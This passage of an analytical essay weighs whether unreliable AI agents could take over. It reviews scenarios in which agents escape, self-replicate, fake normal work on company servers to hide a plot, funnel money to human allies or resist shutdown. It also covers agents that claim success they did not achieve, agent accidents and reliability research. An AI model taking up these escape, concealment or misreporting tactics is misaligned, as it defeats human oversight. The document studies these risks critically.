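The blogger Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) fills in most of Aguirre's missing steps, largely by giving the agents human help. It rewrites the OpenBrain story from mid-2026 onwards. In his version, someone releases a capable open model, so the agents don't have to steal weights. People then send agents out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more, and the agents spend most of their income on more computing power. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them. Roughly 70% exist to make money, and another 20% wage cyberwarfare and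 started with resources from states.

By early 2027 the number has reached about a million. Governments make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but many agents get round the checks by hacking, using stolen identities or paying people to help. At one cloud company, someone realises that an unusual customer must be a very capable AI. If he reported it, the authorities would probably confiscate it without compensation, so he copies the weights and sells access to them.

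No known incident of 2026 involves anything close to 100,000 agents supporting themselves. The timing of Ånestrand's story matters less than how little his agents achieve. They lag behind the leading companies' models and can improve themselves only through better scaffolds and fine-tuning (a limited amount of extra training). Most of their attacks on infrastructure fail. The constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the story ends with two blocs of countries sharing power under a treaty. Ånestrand describes a plausible way for agents to support themselves, but he agrees with Ngo and Wijk that surviving is much easier than taking over.

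Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several other stories in which escaped agents fare better. In one, an AI called Clippy raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, hijacks a billion devices through a single software flaw and wipes out humanity within a month. In another, copies of an AI called U3 escape onto the internet while the original stays with its developer and keeps improving on the company's chips. The second plan looks more practical because it doesn't rely on a billion household devices to do the work of a data centre.

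### Staying where the chips are

In the original *AI 2027*, OpenBrain supplies the chips, electricity and staff, so its agents don't have to support themselves on the open internet. Its safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but *AI 2027* adds that how effectively it could keep this up over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". This concedes a good deal to the sceptics, and the plot can go on even if they are right about escape.

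Karnofsky explains how agents inside a company might use its resources for their own ends. In his scenario, they exploit security holes in the company's servers to fake normal work. Meanwhile, they use the servers as a headquarters, or send money to outside accounts so that human allies can buy property and rent servers elsewhere. The authorities would struggle to detect these sites, because on paper they would belong to people. The agents behave well most of the time, which encourages companies to run more of them. They wait until enough of them can act together, just as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

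Karnofsky openly assumes that the agents share a hostile goal and cooperate, and he leaves the reasons for another essay. The plan he describes also requires them to keep a secret for a long time, which is harder with many copies. If all 200,000 copies of Agent-3 were in on a plot, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of making an incriminating mistake, one of them would make such a mistake about every five days. Someone at the company would still have to notice it and understand what it meant.

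OpenBrain makes this much harder for itself with Agent-3. Earlier models reasoned in text that people could read, but Agent-3 also reasons in long lists of numbers, which people find very hard to interpret. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI systems keep reasoning in mostly honest English, their bad aims will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

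Discovery would also put the agents' supplies at risk. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* considers it plausible that Agent-4, OpenBrain's next model, would not "go down without a fight". To survive a shutdown, Agent-4 would need chips and money that OpenBrain couldn't take away, and the sceptics' objections to escaped agents would apply to it too.

### Agents that do not get stuck

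The simplest reply to the sceptics is that takeover scenarios describe agents too capable to get stuck at a login page. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use everything a person working virtually can use, from a keyboard to the internet. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do, which would include resetting a password. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, where a spectator can easily predict the winner without being able to predict the moves.

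This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weak agent's failures show what a much stronger agent would do. But it works only by defining the agent as one that doesn't fail, and that definition is no reason to think such an agent will exist next year, or ever. Such an agent also wouldn't be certain to take over. A remote worker can get past a login page, but very few could defeat a government. That is why Karnofsky adds hundreds of millions of copies, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume an intelligence far beyond any human's.

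Forecasting when such an agent will arrive requires other evidence, usually the growth in time horizons. *AI 2027* calculated that if this growth kept speeding up, agents could have an 80% success rate by March 2027 on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, measured in spring 2026, was about 4 hours. To reach even one working year, which is about 500 times as long, the horizon would have to double nine times in a year, or about once every six weeks. When the scenario came out, the horizon was doubling about every four months. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median forecast for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half.

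Amodei also bases his date on the pace of progress, and his picture of how a swarm might behave on the July agents. Neither is a test of whether agents could keep a botnet running for months while its victims tried to shut it down.

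## The case that unreliable agents are dangerous without taking over

An agent far too erratic to keep a botnet running for months could still do serious damage in an afternoon. A takeover would require agents to get a long series of things right while people tried to stop them, but a single mistake in a place where it matters is enough to cause an accident. The museum's agent needed no skill to publish donors' home addresses. It did so because it had lost track of its instructions.

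People who take this view agree with sceptics that agents are unreliable, but don't find this reassuring. They expect accidents, and worry about what flawed agents could do in large numbers or if criminals used them.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and borrows a standard formula from statistics:

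Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average.

Suppose the museum asks an agent many times to date a photograph taken in 1920. If the agent always answers 1930, its bias is 10 years and its variance is 0, so its error is 10² = 100. If it answers 1910 half the time and 1930 the other half, its average is right, so its bias is 0 and its error of 100 is all variance. If it answers 1918 half the time and 1934 the other half, its average is 1926. The squared bias is then 6² = 36 and the variance is 8² = 64, so the error is again 100.

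The study defines error incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 for the agent that always answers 1930, 1 for the agent that is right on average, and 0.64 for the agent that answers 1918 or 1934.

Multiple-choice questions have no average year, so there the study splits up probabilities instead:

E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the set of probabilities that puts everything on the correct option, and f is the set the model gives in one run. f̄ is a kind of average of f over many runs, and E is the average over those runs. CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty for putting too little probability on the correct option. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D(y ‖ f̄) replaces squared bias, and E[D(f̄ ‖ f)] replaces variance.

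### What the models did

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would want to survive. They ran the experiments in summer 2025, so these models are now old.

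For every task and model, the share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in runs longer than the median than in shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had no such consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than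 they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a company's database.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a goal its developers trained it on but chose badly.

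### What "incoherence" leaves out

The best-known criticism came from RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that readers would take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense, when the study measures only the share of error that comes from variance.

The coding tasks show how much the two meanings can differ. The study gives an agent 1 for each automatic test its code passes and 0 for each it fails. If an agent passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Their sum, the error, is 1 − p. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. An agent that passes 99% of the time therefore has an error incoherence of 0.99, even though most people would call it dependable.

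Two of the study's authors replied under RobertM's post. One agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and said the study had not examined whether the errors within a single run point the same way. The other apologised for a hastily written blog summary and revised it, but stood by the paper.

They still disagreed about how model size affects incoherence. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that incoherence stays level or falls as models grow. The author who defended the paper answered that it rises with intelligence in two of three settings. One of those two is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Such rankings are weak evidence about how an agent will behave.

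RobertM accepted that the study could have honestly reported a result about length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what even that result means. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long chain could justify any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that it lumps together failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

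The study is good evidence that the errors of 2025 models varied more from run to run on longer tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Even a commenter who defended the study thought a fair summary would call it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be confused rather than scheming.

Agents' failures can also be systematic without being part of a plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes "apparent-success-seeking", in which an AI tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Such an agent might skip the difficult entries and tell the museum that all 4,000 were in place. Redwood attributes most of this behaviour to a jumble of motivations that worked well in training, and doesn't think it is intentional sabotage. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, similarly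 places current cases in a grey area between unintended harm and persistent harmful goals.

### Flawed agents that copy themselves

eggsyntax (2026), in *Personality Self-Replicators*, describes a way for agents to spread without stealing any weights. OpenClaw is a free scaffold that became hugely popular in early 2026. What distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which hold its personality and instructions. Anyone can download the rest of the scaffold, and the model itself stays with an AI company, which answers the agent's requests over the internet. Even if the agent also copied its notes and history, the files would probably come to less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights.

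In eggsyntax's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account with a hosting company to set up a server, downloads OpenClaw, adds its own files and starts the copy. This is harmless as long as Alice monitors both agents. It becomes a problem if nobody controls the copy, or if the copy pays its bills by running cryptocurrency scams.

Such agents are easy to copy because they rely on other people for the expensive parts, which also makes them vulnerable. The hosting company can shut down the server, the AI company can refuse the requests, and banks can block the payments. eggsyntax noted in March that only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long, so a few companies could have done a lot then to stop an outbreak. An agent that used an open-weight model and a hosting network with no central owner would be much harder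 to shut down.

Unreliability would protect people less from self-replicating agents than from a takeover. If an agent tries to copy itself twenty times and fails eighteen times, it still leaves two working copies, and the population can double. The copies can also edit their own files, which would create the variation needed for the natural selection that Segerie feared. eggsyntax therefore thinks it would be much easier to stop an outbreak early than after this kind of evolution had begun.

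eggsyntax compares personality self-replicators to computer viruses, which cost people money, waste their time and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. In 2021 the authorities of eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a family of malicious software, but it was spreading again within a year. eggsyntax thinks personality self-replicators are unlikely to be an existential threat, and considers them much less dangerous than agents that can copy their own weights. He expects them sooner, though, because they need much less skill, and suggests they might serve as a rehearsal for something worse.

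### People who supply what agents lack

Most failures that would stop an autonomous agent are minor if a person is helping it. A criminal can restart a stuck run, pay for more tokens, read a security code from a phone and choose the next target. The agent then only has to be good at the parts the criminal finds slow or difficult.

This is why some experts think people misusing agents are the nearer danger. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quoted outside experts on a test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told agents to hack deliberately vulnerable machines and copy themselves onto them. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the realistic near-term concern was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. He thought self-replication was probably less urgent for now than ransomware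 and stolen passwords.

Amodei treats misuse as a danger separate from AI acting on its own. He says that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that followed instructions perfectly would be a country of mercenaries. Terrorists could use some of them to cause destruction on a scale they could never manage alone, and a dictator or a rogue company could use the whole country to seize power.

One can even argue that a catastrophe needs no agency in the AI at all. Takeover arguments usually assume a system that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain by having power over people, and outperforms the best humans at work that brings power. But a person can do the planning and already understands power. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and people chose its target and planned the attack for years. A far more capable system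 with no more agency than Stuxnet might let a small group gain permanent control over everyone else. This would not be an AI takeover, because humans would be in charge, but most of humanity would lose as much as it would in one.

Misuse of AI is an example of an old problem, powerful technology in the wrong hands. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI could also write propaganda or plan a coup, and people could copy it for almost nothing. This kind of catastrophe could come sooner than an AI takeover because the AI needs fewer abilities.

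Human direction also creates problems for the plotters. They have to communicate, they can direct only so many systems at once, and the police can arrest them. They would also need reliable tools, because a group that wants lasting control can't make many mistakes that alert its opponents and still succeed. The argument is therefore more convincing for one devastating attack, where an error may not matter once the damage is done, than for permanent rule.

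### A wrong aim in one run out of a thousand

One objection to the idea that agents will fail by accident rather than by design is that agents are getting better. Amodei expects long-term coherence to increase with capability, because agents need it to finish longer tasks. A commenter on RobertM's post found it ridiculous to expect agents to become less coherent when the industry is competing to lengthen the time horizons METR measures. The author who defended the study replied that companies work to reduce errors overall, but make no real effort to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

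Both sides could be right, because one is talking about the amount of variance and the other about variance's share of total error. Suppose an agent's error falls from 100 to 10 while the share due to variance rises from 60% to 90%. Its variance falls from 60 to 9, so the agent is much steadier, even though it would score as more incoherent on the study's measure.

RobertM also asked why anyone should feel safe with a model that had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If he meant the squared bias, an agent that does what it should in 999 runs out of 1,000 and something harmful in the other would have almost exactly these numbers, and its error incoherence would be 0.999. Yet in the harmful run it might competently pursue a single harmful aim from beginning to end. The study's author answered that such a model would still be much safer, because its wrong goals would be less likely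 to agree across copies or over time. The claim about copies is reasonable, but the claim about time is harder to support, since the study compared the results of separate runs and did not measure whether an agent sticks to one aim within a run.

An agent that behaves well in tests while it waits for an opportunity is another problem, because its few errors might look like harmless noise. The author replied that a deceptive agent counts as bias in the framework, because it consistently causes an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the agent acts, but a test can only count errors the agent makes during the test.

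How much a rare wrong aim matters depends on what one copy of an agent can do. If a company ran 200,000 copies, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and one in a thousand had a wrong aim, that would be 200 copies. They would have to find one another, agree on a goal and avoid the attention of the 199,800 copies still doing their jobs before they could attempt a takeover. But one of them might be enough to cause a disaster if it had access to a power grid or a laboratory that makes viruses.

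## How fast success falls as tasks get longer

LeCun's argument about long plans takes one line of algebra. Suppose an agent has the same small chance, e, of making an error at every step. It gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two in a row with probability (1 − e)², and n in a row with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The chance of finishing without a mistake shrinks towards zero as the number of steps, n, grows, however small the error rate, e, is. It halves about every 70 steps at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. If the museum's job takes 400 steps, an agent with a 1% error rate has less than a 2% chance of finishing it without a mistake, while an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 67% chance.

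The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of a mistake stays the same whatever has happened so far, and that no error can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that these assumptions describe the systems people run. Miranda instead proposes a process with two states, on track and off track, in which the agent has some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time, whether the job has 400 steps or 40,000. Miranda suggests testing which process fits better on systems that have an automatic checker, such as software that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof, but reports no results.

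Some errors can't be repaired, such as publishing the donors' addresses. LeCun's formula still applies to these, with e set to their much lower rate. If one error in a hundred is irreparable, the chance of avoiding an irreparable error halves about every 7,000 steps instead of every 70.

A better version of LeCun's argument drops the assumption that errors are independent. A language model learns largely by imitating text that people wrote, and people seldom write anything that continues from the odd mistakes a model makes. After its first mistake, the model is in a situation unlike most of what it learned from, so it might be more likely to make another. Success would then fall even faster than the formula predicts.

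### A test with simple sums

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that failed had failed to carry out a plan it already had. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

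When they answered without writing out any reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though their accuracy on the first step was almost the same.

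The models' accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models did worse as the researchers planted more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and making models larger did not eliminate it. The better version of LeCun's argument predicts this effect.

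Training models to reason before they answer kept earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards success at a task, which may weaken the habit of continuing the preceding text. The software also removes their old reasoning from the history, so they may approach each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason first, but telling those models to check their own answers helped only partly.

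Reasoning also let models add more numbers in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six, whereas R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, could add more than 100. GPT-5 added 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432.

These results come from 2025 models doing toy arithmetic, and the test counts any mistake as a failure, so it does not show how well a model corrects its mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent tasks, including web shopping. Their results count against LeCun's first assumption because errors were not independent. This made plain models do worse than the formula predicts, but a change in training removed the problem.

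The researchers also turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, a model that is right 99% of the time can manage 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation. On long tasks it is a tenfold gain. The algebra that makes long plans look hopeless at one error rate makes them look feasible at a slightly lower one, so it can't settle whether agents will manage them.

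### Ord's half-life

Real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, which makes e hard to measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by using human working time instead. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

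S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the formula, the horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 1% to 0.1%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less.

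Agents would then still become highly reliable, but with a delay. Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months, as METR had found, and calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years.

Ord presented the constant failure rate as a rough pattern and the evidence for it as suggestive. A constant rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the pattern was right, he thought, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

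People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing parts that had gone wrong, or that the data might combine stronger and weaker workers. If each person has a constant hazard rate but the rates differ, the average success rate falls more slowly than any single constant rate would allow. According to a footnote, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curve for agents.

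### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, named after the engineer Waloddi Weibull:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He puts k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but nearly the same k as older ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average, but its k was similar to the others', which puzzled him.

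For a given 50% horizon, a lower k makes success more likely on tasks longer than the horizon and less likely on shorter ones. Agents would therefore be better at month-long tasks than Ord first thought, but less reliable on ten-minute ones.

A third curve, the log-logistic, fits at least as well. METR uses this curve, in which the odds of failure grow by the same factor every time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes this factor about 1.8. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he stresses that the two differ greatly at the extremes. He says that the log-logistic's 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and that which one is right can't be determined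 from the data.

### A month of work

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon. A task that would take a person a month, or 167 working hours, is 13.9 times as long. Under a constant hazard rate, the agent's chance of success on that task is 0.5 to the power of 13.9. With k = 0.6, the exponent falls to 13.9 to the power of 0.6, or about 4.9.

| Curve | Chance of completing the 167-hour task | 99% horizon |
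|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.006% | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | 3.5% | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, METR's average slope | 9% | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 16% | half a second |

All four curves give the same chance of success on a 12-hour task, but their chances for a month's work differ by a factor of about 2,500. The last column is a reason to distrust them at the extremes, because it is implausible that a worker who can do 12-hour tasks half the time is dependable only for half a second. The size of the disagreement also depends on which fitted numbers one uses. With these average values, the log-logistic and the Weibull for agents differ by a factor of about six, instead of Ord's 20.

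The month's work is also far longer than any of METR's tasks, which stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. The horizon is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and with k fixed at 0.6, this alone moves the chance of completing the month's work from 0.3% to 30%. Any single figure for month-long tasks therefore depends mostly on the assumptions chosen.

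### Whether agents really get steadier

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that, even with a k of 0.6, the curves cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the first week, for the reason given in Ord's footnote.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are awkward, with a half-life of one hour, the rest are straightforward, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the hazard rate within each task is constant. At 8 hours the average success rate is 36%, nearly all of it from straightforward tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, doubling the length to 16 hours would square the success rate, giving 13%. The actual average is 25%, because the agent was already failing almost all the awkward tasks at 8 hours and its success rate on straightforward tasks falls more slowly. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly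 conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail per hour as a task goes on.

Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with a gentle enough slope, which includes METR's average one, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. A Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6, so it could be 1, or 2. (Zhao quotes Hamilton's range for the best agents as 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the month-long task would succeed only about 0.06% of the time.)

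Repeating the same task can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate within tasks is constant, an agent should succeed at a 4-hour task twice in a row as often as it succeeds once at an 8-hour task. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the single task with the same success rate as the repeated pair would be longer than 8 hours, and if the hazard rate rises, it would be shorter.

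When Zhao applied this to METR's records, none of the models showed clear signs of a falling hazard rate, and the results for the five leading models in METR's older dataset pointed to a rising one. In the newer dataset, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that the mixture of awkward and straightforward tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even if the rise is real, it could mean either that agents accumulate errors as they go or that longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. Zhao is the preprint's only author, used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and reports having checked the proofs personally. The preprint's negative point is more secure because it depends only on the algebra.

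The Weibull and log-logistic curves can still describe average success at each task length, but they are no longer evidence that agents, like people, become less likely to fail as they get further into a long task. The next step would be to run agents on the same task at several lengths and record where they fail, as Sinha and colleagues did with addition tasks.

### What failure costs

Each failed attempt uses up computing power, so unreliability can become a shortage of resources. If an agent succeeds with probability p and tries again after every failure, it needs 1/p attempts on average. With a cost of c per attempt,

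expected cost per success = c / p

Suppose the agent costs $20 to run for each hour the task would take a person, and a person costs $100 an hour. One attempt at the month-long task then costs $3,340, against $16,700 for the person. Including failed attempts, a success costs about $52 million under a constant hazard rate, about $97,000 with k = 0.6, and about $36,000 on the log-logistic curve. A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's grows faster, because longer tasks need both longer attempts and more of them.

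On these figures, month-long tasks are uneconomic for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, and this limits what a rogue agent, or a reckless owner, could afford to attempt. Some people conclude the same about agents in general. Cheaper computing power would help less than one might expect, because it reduces c but doesn't change p. With k = 0.6, the price of running the agent would have to fall by more than 80% before the agent could match the person on cost.

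A longer horizon helps far more because it raises p. If recent models can handle about a week of human work, as the third-hand figure from The Information suggests, with k = 0.6 they have a 20% chance of completing the month-long task, and a success costs about $17,000, roughly what the person charges. The conclusion that such tasks are uneconomic may therefore already be out of date for the best models, although a success would still cost about $60,000 under a constant hazard rate.

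Somebody also has to check whether each attempt succeeded. If checking takes a person a fifth of the task's length, it adds $3,340 to the cost of each attempt. At a 3.5% success rate, the checker would spend about 970 hours to get one good result, even if computing power were free, while doing the job by hand takes 167. In general, when checking takes a fraction f of the time needed to do the work, agents save human time only if their success rate is higher than f. They are therefore more likely to save time in programming, where automatic tests can often replace the human checker, than in work that somebody has to read and judge.

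The cost formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which is often false. Fithian compared repeated runs by the same AI on the same task. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An average success rate of 3.5% might therefore mean that the agent can reliably complete a few month-long projects and can never complete the others. A company with a hundred different projects could try each of them once and pay roughly the average price per success, but an agent committed to one particular project might retry until its money ran out.

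An agent that had to support itself would do better with short jobs. At the same prices, an attempt at a 12-hour job costs $240, and a person would charge $1,200. The agent covers its costs if it succeeds more than a fifth of the time, and at its 50% horizon it succeeds half the time. This generously assumes that customers pay the full human rate for the work that succeeds and keep hiring the agent despite its failures. Even so, an agent could in principle support itself long before it could carry out a month-long plan.

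### Checking the work in stages

All these figures depend on treating the month as a single attempt that succeeds or fails at the end. People seldom run projects that way, and they don't have to run agents that way.

The month's work can be divided into fourteen 12-hour pieces. Somebody checks and saves each piece before the agent starts the next, so a failure loses 12 hours of work instead of the whole month's. The agent needs two attempts per piece on average, which brings the project's cost to $6,720. If the checker spends a fifth of each attempt's length reviewing it, the cost doubles to $13,440, still less than the person's $16,700. Every curve in the table gives the same success rate at 12 hours and therefore the same result, so most of the dispute over the curve's shape stops mattering once a project has good checkpoints.

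Dividing a task into pieces does not by itself raise the chance of success. If fourteen agents each do one piece with a 50% chance of failure, and nobody checks their work, all fourteen succeed 0.006% of the time. The gain comes from catching a bad piece before other work depends on it. Checkpoints also let the scaffold start each piece with a clean history, which Sinha and colleagues found reduces self-conditioning in models prone to it.

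Checks also miss errors. If a tenth of the failed pieces get past the checker, about 9% of the accepted pieces are bad, and the chance that all fourteen are sound is 0.91¹⁴, or about 26%. This is LeCun's formula with pieces in place of steps and undetected errors in place of errors. The result is much better than 3.5%, but a project that needs every piece to be right would still usually fail. If the checker missed only one failed piece in a hundred, the chance of success would rise to 87%.

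How much checkpoints help therefore depends on the work. They suit software, where a test can reject a faulty piece in seconds and the agent can restore the previous version. They help less when a flaw shows up only after the pieces are combined, or when every piece passes its test but the plan was wrong. They help least when an action changes how other people behave, because an agent that has lost a bank manager's trust can't regain it by restoring earlier files.

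## Whether agents notice their errors and recover

How much checkpoints and error repair help depends on how often a person or a program catches the mistakes. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, mostly by reviewing records of the agents' runs step by step.

### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures all four separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. Kapoor's group at Princeton, which also includes Narayanan, took this approach from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want to know how a system fails as well as how often.

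Consistency mainly measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while an agent that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. The full measure also compares the agent's actions and costs across attempts.

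To measure robustness, the researchers make tools fail at random, change the format of the data, or reword the instructions, then divide the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its original accuracy. They measure predictability by how well the agent judges its own work. After each task, the agent gives its confidence that it succeeded. Its score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident but fails has a squared gap of 0.81 for that task.

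The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity of a breach. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA.

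The overall gain was small, but some changes were larger. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and on both benchmarks repeated attempts at the same task still often ended differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, contrary to the popular picture of an agent stuck on an error message. Many models did worse when someone merely reworded the request. The test of tool faults was fairly gentle, though. They injected each fault with a probability of 20%, so trying again may often have been enough. Trying again would not have fixed a lasting fault like the museum's expired password.

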